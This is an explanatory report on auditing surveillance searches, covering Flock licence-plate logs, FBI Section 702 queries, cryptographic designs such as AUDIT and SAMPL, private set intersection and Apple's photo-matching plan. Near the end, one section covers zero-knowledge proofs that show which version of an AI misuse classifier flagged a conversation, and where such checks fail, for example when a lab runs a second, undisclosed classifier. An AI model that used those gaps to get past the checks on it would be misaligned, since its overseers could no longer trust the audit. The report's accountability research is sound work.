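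The analysis did not estimate how many searches were improper, and it could not have done so from the reasons alone. An officer looking for a stolen car may type "LMAO" out of boredom, and a stalker will probably type something plausible. But the entries do show that the departments were not reading their logs or did not mind what they read, since a supervisor would need no training to spot an entry like "asdfg".

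Flock had already introduced a word filter in June 2025 to block forbidden searches, such as abortion-related ones in states that protect that data. According to the ACLU, officers found that they could get through by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason. HaveIBeenFlocked reports that Flock did not log the searches its filter blocked, so an officer could pick another reason and try again. If so, the logs lack the best evidence of intent, which is the first reason the officer gave.

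In late 2025 Flock replaced the free-text box with a menu of offence types. An officer who chooses "Other" must still type a reason. The EFF called the change a loss for transparency, and TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) reports that many officers select "other". A menu makes logs easier to count and filter, but a false reason chosen from it looks the same as a true one.

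Even an honestly logged reason may not show whether a search was justified. The EFF found that many officers searched the network with terms like "protest" without naming a crime, although a few were investigating real threats against protesters, as in three Arizona searches for "no kings rock threat". The magazine Reason describes a police chief who could not explain a search by one of his officers, who was working with the Drug Enforcement Administration. The logged reason was "immigration violation", which Illinois law does not accept as grounds for sharing plate data.

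Bob Sklar, a persistent critic of his local government in North Manchester, Indiana, found 63 searches of his license plate over about a year. The reasons included "PATROL", "Locate" and his own surname. After local agencies refused to give him details, InvestigateTV confirmed dozens of the searches using logs from other states. The agencies told the reporters that the searches were legitimate, and the sheriff's office cited officer safety during traffic stops. Indiana has no statewide law on plate readers, so no clear rule governed the searches. The log could only show Sklar that they had happened, and he now takes back roads.

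### Searches from out of town

Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilians audit its officers' licence plate searches every quarter and uses software that reports unusual activity to supervisors. *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026), by DeFlock The USA, a group that campaigns against licence plate cameras, calls the programme well governed but explains that it covers little of the activity, because the civilians review searches by Bluffton's own accounts while outside agencies also search the town's cameras.

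The group analysed five months of network logs from a rural county in North Carolina and found 6,389,309 searches by 4,129 agencies. Police in Houston, more than 1,200 miles away, ran 327,222 of them, and the FBI ran 92,716. In a sample of 300,000 searches, all covered more than one camera network, and 84.4 per cent covered more than a thousand at once.

The county received about 42,000 searches a day, more than any sheriff's office could review by hand. It also had little reason to review them, since most had probably included its cameras only because they were on the list. Each agency can therefore assume that the searching department is checking the searches, while that department may be relying on a one-word reason.

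Checking that each search came from a real officer's account is not enough, because someone else may be using the login. DeFlock The USA says that a Savannah officer's husband, a federal immigration agent, used her login for nearly a thousand searches across six states. Every log entry would have named her.

### What the company's audit tool adds

In April 2026 Flock launched Audit Assistance, which looks for patterns outside an agency's typical usage, according to Security Systems News. These include repeated searches of one plate, bursts of searches in the middle of the night, and searches of one plate under several case numbers. The agency's administrator reviews whatever the tool flags. This approach suits detecting stalking, where each search looks ordinary and only the repetition is suspicious.

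Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, announced that all of Flock's police customers must adopt the tool by the end of 2026, and that more than a third had already done so voluntarily. Flock will also suspend users whose activity meets its criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator reviews it, and will require a case code for every search. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but each such search goes to the administrator.

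The case code is the more useful change because an auditor can check it against the department's case files. Flock had offered the option since July 2025 and told the Post that it had not made the option compulsory sooner because it expected more local officials to turn it on themselves.

The audit tool is harder to assess because Flock keeps its criteria secret, arguing that disclosure would help bad officers avoid detection. That is a reasonable fear, but an independent evaluator could test the tool without making the criteria public, and none has. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project told the Post that the tool should not replace human audits until there is evidence that it works. A tool that compares officers with their agency's normal behaviour may also miss misuse that is common throughout a department.

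A warning about misuse may go to the person responsible for it. In some towns the police chief is the Flock administrator, and several chiefs are among those fired or charged. One in Georgia searched his former girlfriend's plate hundreds of times. Staffing also matters. The Institute for Justice says of its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, that effective review is impossible when too few people are responsible for it.

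### How many records an auditor has to read

An auditor without a pattern-finding tool can read a random sample. If a fraction *p* of all searches is improper, the chance that a sample of *n* records includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one search in a thousand is improper, a sample of 100 records has about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of including an improper search. A sample of 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. As a rule of thumb, if a proportion *p* of searches is improper, an auditor needs to read about 3/*p* records for a 95 per cent chance of including one.

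San Francisco's 299 searches made up one in 20,000 records, so a random sample would have needed about 60,000 records for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A sample of 3,000 would have had only a 14 per cent chance. The department did better than a random sample would have because the entries contained distinctive words.

If an auditor reads 3,000 random records and finds no improper searches, the true rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. A log of six million searches could still contain nearly 6,000 improper ones.

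This assumes that the auditor recognises every improper search they read. If they recognise only one in ten, because the other nine carry plausible reasons, they need a sample ten times larger, 30,000 records instead of 3,000, for the same chance of catching one. If every abuser enters "investigation" as the reason, the auditor could read the whole log without catching anyone.

A useful auditor therefore needs access to case files, knowledge of the rules and the authority to question officers. At five minutes a record, one person would need about six weeks to review 3,000 records, and longer to check each one against a case file.

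When an auditor suspects stalking, sorting the search log works far better than sampling it. A computer can count how often each officer searched each plate and list the highest counts first. Ayala's 124 searches of one plate in two months would have been near the top of such a list, whatever reasons he gave for them.

### The FBI's searches under Section 702

The FBI's auditors can judge the reasons for searches much better. Lawyers from the Justice Department's National Security Division review the searches, can ask agents for the facts behind them, and report violations to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The FBI has had its own internal audit office since 2020, and the department's inspector general reviews how well the arrangement works.

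In 2018 Congress required a record of every search for an American. The FBI proposed to log all its searches without marking which ones concerned Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rejected this in October 2018, and an appeals court agreed the next year. The FBI then had to record searches for Americans separately, and agents had to write a justification before reading the messages those searches returned. The 2018 opinion also described a search in which the FBI had used about 70,000 identifiers linked to its own employees and contractors, against its general counsel's advice.

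Better records exposed a much larger problem. A court opinion from April 2022, which the government declassified a year later, described more than 278,000 improper searches, most of them from 2020 and early 2021. One analyst had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, although only eight had enough connection to foreign activity to justify it. Agents had also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests of summer 2020. Many agents had misunderstood the legal standard and wrote down honest reasons that did not meet it, and as in San Francisco, these were the violations a log could most easily catch.

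The FBI then changed its systems. From 2021, agents had to opt in to searching Section 702 data, which some systems had previously included by default, and needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from nearly three million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 the next year and 57,000 the year after. These totals exaggerate the fall, because a single hacking investigation accounted for well over half of the first figure. By 2023 the court was citing an error rate below 2 per cent, but it was also worried about how few searches the reviewers had read.

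The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which Congress passed in April 2024, requires the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American within 180 days. A supervisor or lawyer must approve each search beforehand, and searches for politicians or journalists need more senior approval. The law also bans searches meant only to find evidence of ordinary crime, with narrow exceptions. The House rejected a stricter proposal to require a warrant in a 212 to 212 tie.

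Auditing every search avoids the risk that a sample will miss violations, and it is feasible because there are now so few searches. At the first full year's violation rate of 1.4 per cent, a random sample of 100 searches would have had about a 75 per cent chance of including a violation, but it would have shown little about the different kinds of violation. A computer could have found the missing approvals, but a lawyer had to judge whether the facts justified a search. Even a complete audit covers only what the FBI counts as a search, so it missed use of the "advanced filter function", which the FBI did not count.

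The law has lapsed, but the audits should continue at least until the court's certifications expire in March 2027, because the court approves the search rules along with the certifications. Congress has to decide what comes next using totals and summaries, since the individual justifications remain secret. Frankle and colleagues designed AUDIT, their proposal for secret court orders, for a public that faces much the same limits on what it can see.

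## Proving that secret orders and searches followed the rules

AUDIT is a design for letting the public check surveillance orders while they are still sealed. It covers orders that American judges issue under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 when police want a customer's data from a technology company. Frankle and colleagues cite the 27,850 requests that Google received from American law enforcement in 2016, many of which were based on such orders. In AUDIT, judges, police and companies post commitments to secret documents in a public log that allows only additions. They attach zero-knowledge proofs that the documents are consistent with each other.

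### How an order moves through AUDIT

An officer who wants a suspect's emails asks a judge for an order, as happens now. The rest of the process leaves a public trail:

1. The judge approves the order and posts a commitment to it, along with the date on which the seal expires. She can publish more, such as the type of crime.
2. The agency posts a commitment to its request to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request fits the judge's order.
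3. The agency sends the company the request, the order and the random padding behind the agency's commitment. The company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the commitment in the log matches the request it received.
4. The company posts a commitment to the data it is about to hand over, with a proof that the data stays within the order, and then sends the data.
5. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open her commitment.

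The published expiry date makes it easier to catch a judge who forgets to unseal an order. Members of the public can also ask an agency to prove something more about a request it has already logged. If the agency refuses, a judge decides whether it must comply.

The log can reveal sensitive information. A proof that points to a particular order shows which judge authorised the request and when. In a quiet district, a single post by the local judge could alert a gang. AUDIT therefore lets a judge sign as an unnamed court within her region, and lets an agency prove that its request matches one of a large group of recent orders without revealing which. Both options protect investigations but give the public slightly less information.

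### What the proofs state

The prototype can prove three kinds of statement:

- **Knowledge.** The agency knows the document and padding behind a commitment, so it could open the commitment if a court required it.
- **Equality.** Two commitments have the same content. For example, the email address in the agency's request is the one in the judge's order.
- **Membership.** A commitment has the same content as one of *N* others, without revealing which one.

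To prove equality, the agency needs the padding that the judge used, so she includes it in the sealed order.

Pedersen commitments let someone prove that two hidden values are equal without revealing either, and the proof is simple enough to follow by hand. Everyone agrees on two public numbers, *g* and *h*, in a form of arithmetic where raising a number to a power is easy but working back from the result to the power is infeasible. Nobody knows which power of *g* gives *h*. To commit to a number *m* with random padding *r*, the judge publishes gᵐhʳ.

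Suppose the judge has committed to an account number as gᵐhʳ, and the agency has committed to the same account as gᵐhˢ, with its own padding *s*. Anyone can divide one commitment by the other. The gᵐ cancels and leaves a number *D*, which equals hᵈ, where *d* is the difference between the two paddings. The agency now has to prove only that it knows *d*:

1. The agency picks a secret random number *k* and sends T = hᵏ.
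2. The checker replies with a random number *e*.
3. The agency sends z = k + e × d.
4. The checker confirms that hᶻ = T × Dᵉ.

If the accounts were different, some power of *g* would be left over in *D*, and the agency could pass only by guessing *e* in advance. The checker learns nothing about *d* because the random *k* masks it. In practice, the agency gets *e* by hashing the commitments with *T*, so it cannot choose a convenient value, and anyone can check the proof later without talking to the agency.

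AUDIT's prototype makes its commitments with SHA-256, a standard hash function that lacks this convenient algebra. It therefore uses a SNARK, a general-purpose proof system that turns a computation into a long list of additions and multiplications and produces a short proof that the prover knows secret inputs satisfying all of them. Setting up a SNARK of this kind requires secret random numbers, and anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and the courts' administrative office, generate the numbers jointly, so that forging a proof would require all of them to cheat.

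### A worked example

Suppose a judge signs an order covering three email accounts and commits to each address separately, as c₁, c₂ and c₃. The agency asks the company for the second account and posts its own commitment, *c*. It then proves this statement:

> There is an address *m*, a number *i* from 1 to 3, and two paddings, such that hashing *m* with one padding gives *c* and hashing *m* with the other gives cᵢ.

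The following table shows who knows what.

| Public | Secret | What a checker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The four commitments | The three addresses | The request concerns an account that the judge approved |
| The proof | The four paddings | The order covers three accounts |
| The date the seal expires | Which account the agency asked for | When the judge and the agency each acted |

If the agency had asked for a fourth account, such as one belonging to an officer's former partner, it would have needed a different address and padding with the same hash as one of the judge's commitments. Nobody can feasibly find such a match. The judge can hide the number of accounts by adding dummy commitments to random text.

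The checker does not learn whether the judge had good grounds for the order, and this proof does not show that the company sent only the second account's emails. The company has to prove that itself, and checking a mailbox's contents against an order is more complicated than any of the three statements in the prototype.

The proofs take little computing time. On a 16-core machine in 2018, each took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to produce. The slowest tests involved long documents or hiding the matching order among 1,000 others. A proof is 287 bytes long, and checking one took at most about a third of a second. If every request that Google received in 2016 had needed a two-minute proof, one computer could have produced them all in about 39 days.

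### Counting orders without pooling them

Courts can also publish totals without showing each other their cases. Suppose a judge has issued 14 orders for data from Google. Her computer picks eleven large random numbers and chooses a twelfth so that all twelve add up to 14, using arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. It sends one number to each of the twelve federal appeals circuits. Each circuit adds up the numbers it receives from every judge in the country, and the twelve subtotals add up to the national total. Any eleven of the judge's numbers look random, so nobody can recover her 14 unless all twelve circuits collude.

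Frankle and colleagues chose this hierarchy because having every judge take a full part in the computation was too slow. The work grew with the square of the number of judges. One total for 300 judges took nearly eight minutes, and the computation would have stalled if a single judge went offline. With twelve judicial circuits doing the computation instead, a total for 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds, not counting the time to send in the numbers, and judges could disconnect after sending them. Questions with a threshold, such as how many courts issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes in the largest tests. The team ran these tests on one computer with made-up data.

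These totals are accurate only if the courts enter correct figures, and AUDIT assumes that the courts are honest. The totals may be most useful for checking everyone else. Companies such as Google and Microsoft already publish how many requests they receive. If a company counted more court orders of the same kind than the courts did, somebody would have been using orders that no judge had logged.

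### When the rules are secret too

Goldwasser and Park (2017) consider a harder case, in which the public may not know the rule an agency is supposed to follow. Some of the law behind American intelligence surveillance is classified. In their design, the public can check that secret records obey a secret rule without learning either. Nobody can backdate a record, and the system can hold agencies accountable for what they delete. One variant can make an agency pay a fee for breaking a regulation without revealing what it did.

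A proof like this shows that the agency followed a rule fixed in advance. Any conduct would pass under a rule that permitted everything, so the proof is of little use unless someone the public trusts, such as a congressional committee, has read the rule and can confirm that it is the one in the log. Even without such a reader, the government could not secretly rewrite the rule afterwards to fit what its agents had done. For example, if EPIC wins its lawsuit over the secret Section 702 opinion, an earlier commitment to the opinion's text would let readers check that the government had released the original.

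### An enforcer between police and companies

SAMPL routes requests and replies through an independent enforcer to try to identify who exceeded an order. Panwar and colleagues, who designed it, criticise AUDIT for relying on honest logging. They also object that AUDIT's proofs show only that an agency knows what the order says, not that the agency complied. This objection is too harsh about requests, because AUDIT's equality proof ties the account in the request to the one the judge approved. It is fairer about replies, because none of the prototype's three statements covers the data the company sends back.

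SAMPL handles replies by preparing for them before any investigation begins. A customer's software encrypts each email but leaves the date readable. The email company groups the messages into batches and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, and the customer signs the root under a pseudonym. When a judge approves surveillance, the enforcer receives a range of dates and a nickname for the target's account, but not the target's real identity. It then checks three things about the company's reply:

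- Every message falls within the dates in the order.
- Every message belongs to a batch that the customer signed, so the company has not invented it.
- The pseudonym on the batch belongs to the nickname in the order, which a zero-knowledge proof shows.

If the reply passes the enforcer's checks, the enforcer forwards the encrypted messages to the agency, and the company gives the agency the key. The enforcer never reads the emails. It checks the agency and the company separately, so it can tell whether the agency asked for too much or the company sent too much. It reports failures to the judge and can publish a notice about repeated failures. On desktop computers, the cryptographic checks on a reply covering 30 people over 50 days took about ten seconds.

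SAMPL requires that the enforcer be honest, that the agency and the company not deal with each other directly, and that all email customers run the signing software. The last requirement is probably the biggest practical obstacle. The enforcer's test can confirm an account and a date range, but checking an order limited to emails about a particular crime would need a form of searchable encryption, which Panwar and colleagues say would reveal more to the enforcer.

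They also concede that it is difficult to stop an agency and a company from getting round the system if both want to. An alternative is to control who can read the data. Frankle and colleagues describe a 2014 design by the computer scientists Kroll, Felten and Boneh that uses cryptography to give agencies access only when they have legal authority, and that records every surveillance action in a log. But much of that log is encrypted, so the public cannot check it as it could check AUDIT's.

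### Proving what an AI classifier did

A zero-knowledge proof could also show which version of an AI classifier assessed a conversation. A tamper-evident log can hold a commitment to each version of the classifier's instructions, but it cannot show which version ran.

Suppose an AI lab screens its users' conversations for attempts to make nerve agents. It publishes a commitment to the classifier's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, and another to the written instructions. It also logs a commitment to each conversation. When the classifier flags a conversation, the lab proves this statement:

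> There are weights *W*, instructions *P* and a conversation *x* that match the three commitments, and running *W* on *P* and *x* produces a flag.

An auditor who checks the proof learns that the flag came from running the committed classifier and instructions on the committed conversation. If an employee had changed the instructions to look for support for a political party, the lab could not produce a valid proof against the original commitment. A regulator could therefore read the instructions once, in private, and later confirm that they were still in use without reading anybody's conversations. The lab could also give a flagged user the padding for their own conversation, so the user could check that the lab had judged what they actually wrote.

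The proof would not show that the flag was correct, since the lab can produce a valid proof even when the classifier makes a mistake. It also could not rule out that the lab had run a second, undisclosed classifier on the same conversation. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the lab has to round the model's weights, and the rounded model might classify a borderline conversation differently from the version that runs on ordinary chips.

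Most research on such proofs is aimed at other uses. *zkComposer* (2026), for instance, addresses the problem that people who pay to use a particular model cannot easily tell whether the provider is running it. But the calculation to be proved is the same kind, so the computing requirements reported in that research are a reasonable guide.

### What these proofs cost

Proving that a neural network ran correctly takes far more computation than running it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) collects most of the proving times below. The Llama-2 figure comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

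| Model | Proof system | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million weights | zkCNN | 88.3 seconds |
| VGG-16 | zkPyTorch, a later system | 2.2 seconds per image |
| Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights | zkLLM | 388.3 seconds |
| A language model with 13 billion weights | zkLLM | Under 15 minutes, for a text of 2,048 tokens |
| Llama-3, a language model with 8 billion weights | zkPyTorch | 150 seconds per token |

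Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. For Llama-2, the proof was 183 kilobytes long and took 2.36 seconds to check.

A lab that screened a million conversations a day would need about 4,500 copies of the prover running constantly to prove every result, at 388 seconds each. Instead, the lab could post its commitments each day, and an auditor could then pick 300 conversations at random for it to prove. As with search logs, a sample of that size would probably expose a lab that had put one conversation in a hundred through a different classifier, because the lab could not prove those results. Three hundred proofs would take one prover about 32 hours, so two provers could keep up. The lab could also prove each flag that led to a ban or a police report.

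That is practical for a classifier the size of Llama-2. For the most advanced models, which are many times larger, *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that proofs cost orders of magnitude more than would be commercially viable, and that none of the four AI vendors it examined offers them. More hardware helps only up to a point. *zkComposer* reports that the recent system zkGPT stopped getting faster after 16 parallel threads on a machine with 192 cores, and that memory limits the size of the model and the text.

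*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model's computation separately, so that many machines can work at once, and links the layers with a chain of hashes. Checking a proof for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Jolt Atlas, a system designed for classification and small language models, which makes it one of the closest matches for a misuse monitor. It describes DeepProve, an open-source system for large language models, as still early-stage infrastructure.

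Much faster methods exist if the auditor accepts a weaker guarantee. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* produces a proof in milliseconds, and checking it takes about 12 milliseconds. But it relies on assumptions about how neural networks behave instead of on cryptography, and it reveals some of the model's weights and activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes. Activations from a private conversation could disclose something about that conversation, so the method suits a customer checking their own results better than an auditor checking other people's. Secure enclaves also take less computation than cryptographic proofs, but they require trust in the chip.

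### What a valid proof can miss

Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) point out in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* that a proof is meaningless if the prover ran it on false data. Something outside the mathematics, such as a contract, an independent auditor or a court order backed by the threat of punishment, has to connect the committed document to the real one. In AUDIT, an agency and a company that collude can post nothing to the log. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to the trial judge, who should ask for the log entries when prosecutors use the data as evidence. This works for criminal cases that go to trial, but much intelligence surveillance never leads to one.

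A proof also needs an exact statement that everyone has agreed on beforehand. Bamberger and colleagues say the method suits cases in which lawyers can turn the legal rule into code. "The account in the request is the account in the order" is easy to code, but "the officer had reasonable suspicion" isn't, because it depends on how a person weighs the facts. A proof can show at most that a judge or lawyer signed a finding of reasonable suspicion. It could therefore have exposed the 49 FBI searches that lacked a lawyer's approval and the 12 that did not follow the limits a lawyer had set, but it could not have shown whether an agent's written facts justified a search.

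Another drawback of fixing the statement in advance is that an auditor who sees only proofs will not find anything unexpected. Bamberger and colleagues warn that disclosing less can make mistakes harder to find. A proof that "an authorised account ran this search" would have been valid for all 299 of San Francisco's improper searches, and only the typed reasons revealed that they were improper. A better statement could have covered this problem, but only if whoever wrote it had anticipated it.

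Proofs that are easy to produce could even lead to more secrecy. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that people who now disclose whole documents, because redacting them takes a lot of work, might prove single facts about them instead. A police force that now releases its search logs could offer a proof of compliance in their place, and the public would lose the information that exposed Ayala. Proofs therefore look most useful for records that would otherwise stay entirely secret, such as sealed orders and Section 702 searches, and least useful as a replacement for logs that are already public.

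Courts would also have to agree to use the system. In 2018 the AUDIT team was exploring a prototype with individual federal judges, according to MIT News, and Judge Smith hoped court administrators would adopt it. Probably no court runs such a system today. Slowness is unlikely to be the reason, since the measured times are short compared with the hours or days a surveillance request already takes.

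### Keeping a commitment secret for decades

Anyone can copy a public log, so a commitment posted today has to hide its content for as long as that content is sensitive. For an intelligence investigation, that could be decades, and the cryptography may be broken before then.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased AI models. They named no algorithms, but said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information to decrypt once they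 can (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). Tsai also quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the mathematics behind most of today's public-key cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve.

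The protection a commitment gives a surveillance log depends on the type of commitment. Every commitment must hide its content from outsiders and bind its author to that content, but none can do both against someone with unlimited computing power. A commitment hides its content perfectly only if any document could have produced the published code. But then an author with unlimited computing power could find a second document that fits the code and claim to have committed to that one.

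Pedersen commitments hide their contents perfectly. For every possible account number, exactly one padding would produce the judge's published code, so an attacker who tried every possibility would have no reason to prefer one account over another. A mathematical breakthrough would damage the binding, because a judge who could work out which power of *g* gives *h* could open her old commitment to a different order.

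AUDIT's prototype uses SHA-256 commitments, which lack this guarantee. Their secrecy depends on nobody finding a serious flaw in the hash function. Nothing in the December announcement suggests that anyone has, but Frankle and colleagues recommend perfectly hiding commitments where a leak could be catastrophic, as in national security. The proofs also stay in the log, so they must hide their secrets just as well, and AUDIT's SNARK does. Goldwasser and Park's design gives the same protection to both the records and the rules.

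SAMPL is more exposed because it posts the order itself to the public log, encrypted with AES, a standard cipher. The judge sends one key only to the agency and the company, and it opens the part that names the target and sets out the evidence. A second key, which the enforcer also receives, opens the rest. Anyone who obtains both keys can read the whole order, even years later. The judge sends the keys over channels protected by public-key encryption. If those channels used RSA or elliptic curves, someone who had recorded the traffic might eventually recover the keys, even if AES remained secure.

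Perfect hiding seems the better choice for surveillance records, because nobody can undo a leak, but courts can prevent a forgery if they learn of the weakness in time. A judge can commit to the same order again under a sounder scheme and prove that the two commitments match before anyone can exploit the flaw. The courts would also need to replace the proof system, because the SNARK in AUDIT's prototype relies on elliptic curves too, and someone who broke them could prove that a request matched an order when it did not.

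## Searches that reveal only the matches

AUDIT's proofs can show that a search followed its order, but the police still hold everything the search returned. Another approach is to return less. If police never receive readable records about bystanders, they cannot misuse or leak them, and an auditor has less to check.

The main tool for these searches is **private set intersection**, a kind of multi-party computation that finds the items several lists have in common and keeps the rest hidden.

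### One phone near three banks

*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) starts from the FBI's "High Country Bandits" investigation. The FBI obtained records of about 150,000 users whose phones were near one of three banks when it was robbed. Only one phone had been near all three, and its owner was one of the robbers. The public does not know whether the FBI kept, shared or investigated the numbers of the nearly 150,000 innocent people in those records.

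Hashing the numbers first would not have protected those people, because phone numbers are as easy to guess as the plates in a search log. For that reason, Trieu (2025), in *Implementing PSI*, calls this approach fast but insecure. The numbers need to be encrypted with a method that no single party can carry out alone.

Suppose phone numbers are tiny and three agencies each choose a secret key: 3, 5 and 7. To lock a number, an agency raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. Phone 5 goes through the agencies like this:

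1. The first agency computes 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10.
2. The second computes 10⁵, which leaves 19.
3. The third computes 19⁷, which leaves 15.

The order of the keys makes no difference, so phone 5 becomes 15 whichever list it is on. The agencies do the same to every phone on all three lists.

| Bank | Phones nearby | Codes after all three locks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 5, 9 | 18, 15, 3 |
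| B | 5, 8, 14 | 15, 13, 20 |
| C | 3, 5, 8 | 16, 15, 13 |

Only code 15 appears on every list. Each agency reverses its own step on that code, which gives phone 5. The other codes stay encrypted. Code 13 appears at banks B and C, so the agencies also learn that some phone was near both, but not which phone. A real system replaces 23 with a number hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can find the keys by trial and error.

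The lists also have to reach the agencies without anyone reading them. In the protocol Segal and colleagues describe, a repository stores each phone number encrypted under all the agencies' keys. This encryption is randomised, so the same number looks different each time and nobody can compare the lists early. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of encryption and adds its lock from the example. The other agencies' layers hide the numbers throughout.

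Any one agency can therefore stop the search. If far more phones match than expected, an agency can delete its key before anyone opens the results, and the others must agree on a narrower warrant. Each agency can also count how often the others use the method. Segal and colleagues suggest three agencies, one for each branch of government.

The protocol took 10.5 minutes to process 150,000 encrypted numbers on three cloud servers, each running eight threads. An earlier version took nearly two hours, though neither time would matter much in an investigation that lasts days.

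### Following a suspect's calls

Segal and colleagues apply the same idea to contact chaining, in which investigators look at the people a suspect has called, then the people those people have called, and so on. If everyone has 30 contacts, three hops reach about 27,000 people, almost all of them irrelevant.

Their protocol limits the search with a warrant that names the target's phone, the maximum number of hops and the maximum number of contacts. The contact limit keeps the search from spreading through places like a popular pizzeria. If the target orders a pizza, everyone else who has called the restaurant is only two hops away. When a number has more contacts than the warrant allows, it stays in the results, but the search does not continue through it. The contact limit does not apply to the target's own phone.

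The search then runs between the agencies and the phone companies:

1. The agencies sign a request and send it to the company that serves the target. Companies ignore any request that lacks an agency's signature.
2. The company returns the target's number, encrypted for all the agencies, and each of the target's contacts, encrypted for the company that serves that contact.
3. The agencies forward the encrypted contacts to those companies, which respond in the same way.
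4. This continues until the search reaches the hop limit.

The agencies get a set of encrypted numbers that no single agency can read. They can then intersect it with another set, such as the numbers of phones near a crime scene, and decrypt only the matches.

In one test, a search that produced 27,338 encrypted numbers took 110 seconds. Another produced about 150,000 in just over ten minutes. The running time grew in proportion to the number of results. The tests used seven cloud servers, three acting as agencies and four as phone companies. The researchers divided data from Pokec, a Slovak social network with 1.6 million users, among the four simulated companies. Real call datasets are much larger and phone companies store them in different ways, so the times are only a guide.

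The protocol protects bystanders only if everyone follows it, at least one agency refuses to collude with the rest, and no phone company passes data to an agency privately. The phone company employees who gave the FBI records in response to verbal requests would have violated the last condition. The agencies also enforce the contact limit themselves, so if they all ignored it, the search would continue through the pizzeria.

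### Counting Americans without opening their messages

Private set intersection can also produce statistics for an auditor. Since 2011, members of Congress have asked how many Americans' communications Section 702 collects "incidentally" through their contact with foreign targets. In 2017 the Director of National Intelligence called an estimate infeasible. Analysts would have had to identify people by hand, which would have taken up their time and intruded on those people's privacy again.

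Kulshrestha and Mayer (2022), in *Estimating Incidental Collection in Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, observe that the facts needed for such an estimate already exist but are split between the intelligence agency and email companies. The agency knows which email addresses appear in the messages it has collected, but often not where their users are. The companies know their users' countries, but not whose messages the agency holds. The agency cannot share its list of addresses without revealing secrets, and the law generally forbids the companies to share their users' locations without legal process.

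Suppose the agency holds four messages involving Alice's address, two involving Bob's and seven involving Chen's. The email companies' lists of users in the United States include Alice and Chen. The agency would learn from the protocol that two American addresses were affected and that they account for 11 messages. It would not learn which addresses they were, and the companies would learn nothing about the agency's list.

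The agency disguises each address with a secret key and puts it in a table beside an encrypted count of its messages. Each company in turn transforms the table so that the agency can open only the rows that match a user in the United States. The last company shuffles the rows. The agency then opens the matching rows, which contain counts it cannot decrypt alone. It adds up the counts while they are still encrypted, and all the parties together decrypt only the total.

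With three people, the agency could work out who the two were, because only Alice's and Chen's messages add up to 11. With millions of addresses, this is much harder, and the parties can add random noise to the totals for more protection.

The largest test, with four parties holding about four million addresses each, took roughly 24 minutes in total on a 128-core server. The protocol missed about 8 per cent of matches because two addresses sometimes landed in the same row. Doubling the size of the table roughly halved the share missed. Kulshrestha and Mayer think the real lists could hold hundreds of millions of addresses or more, and they expect the calculation to remain practical because it would run about once a year.

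The result would be an estimate, because the protocol would count addresses instead of people and use location instead of nationality. It would miss Americans abroad and include foreign visitors. If the agency left addresses out of its table, the total would be too low and the protocol would not reveal the omission. The estimate would help Congress judge the scale of the programme, much as AUDIT's court totals would, but it would not show whether any particular search was lawful.

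The main obstacles are legal and political. Intelligence professionals told Kulshrestha and Mayer that agencies might not take part without clear direction from Congress, and people in the industry told them that companies feared lawsuits. Kulshrestha and Mayer recommend a pilot programme that would require the agencies to participate and limit the companies' liability. The campaign group Restore the Fourth has since complained that the government still has not published an estimate.

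### Apple's plan to match photos

Apple made the best-known proposal for private matching in August 2021, when it announced that it would check photos customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against a list of known child sexual abuse images. Child-safety organisations such as America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children would supply the list.

Each phone would first convert a photo into a 96-bit code with a program called NeuralHash. An ordinary hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so anyone could evade detection by resizing a picture. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, meant to give the same code to pictures that look alike. The phone would also hold a copy of the list, but Apple would disguise the codes with a secret key and fill the empty slots with random values. According to the security blog Educated Guesswork, this would prevent the phone from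 determining which codes were on the list.

The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each photo. Each matching photo would give Apple one piece of a key, and Apple could open the matching vouchers only after collecting enough pieces. Apple published the protocol, and its engineers put the threshold at about 30 matches. Apple would then check reduced versions of the photos with a second perceptual hash, and a person would review any that still matched before anyone reported the customer.

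The threshold matters because perceptual hashes can produce false matches. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran NeuralHash on about 200,000 photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 cases in which clearly different pictures shared a code. Photos without people produced none. They also found that about 65 per cent of near-identical face photos did not share a code. Apple's design would also have accepted close matches, so it would have missed fewer pictures but wrongly matched more. Apple reproduced all the results.

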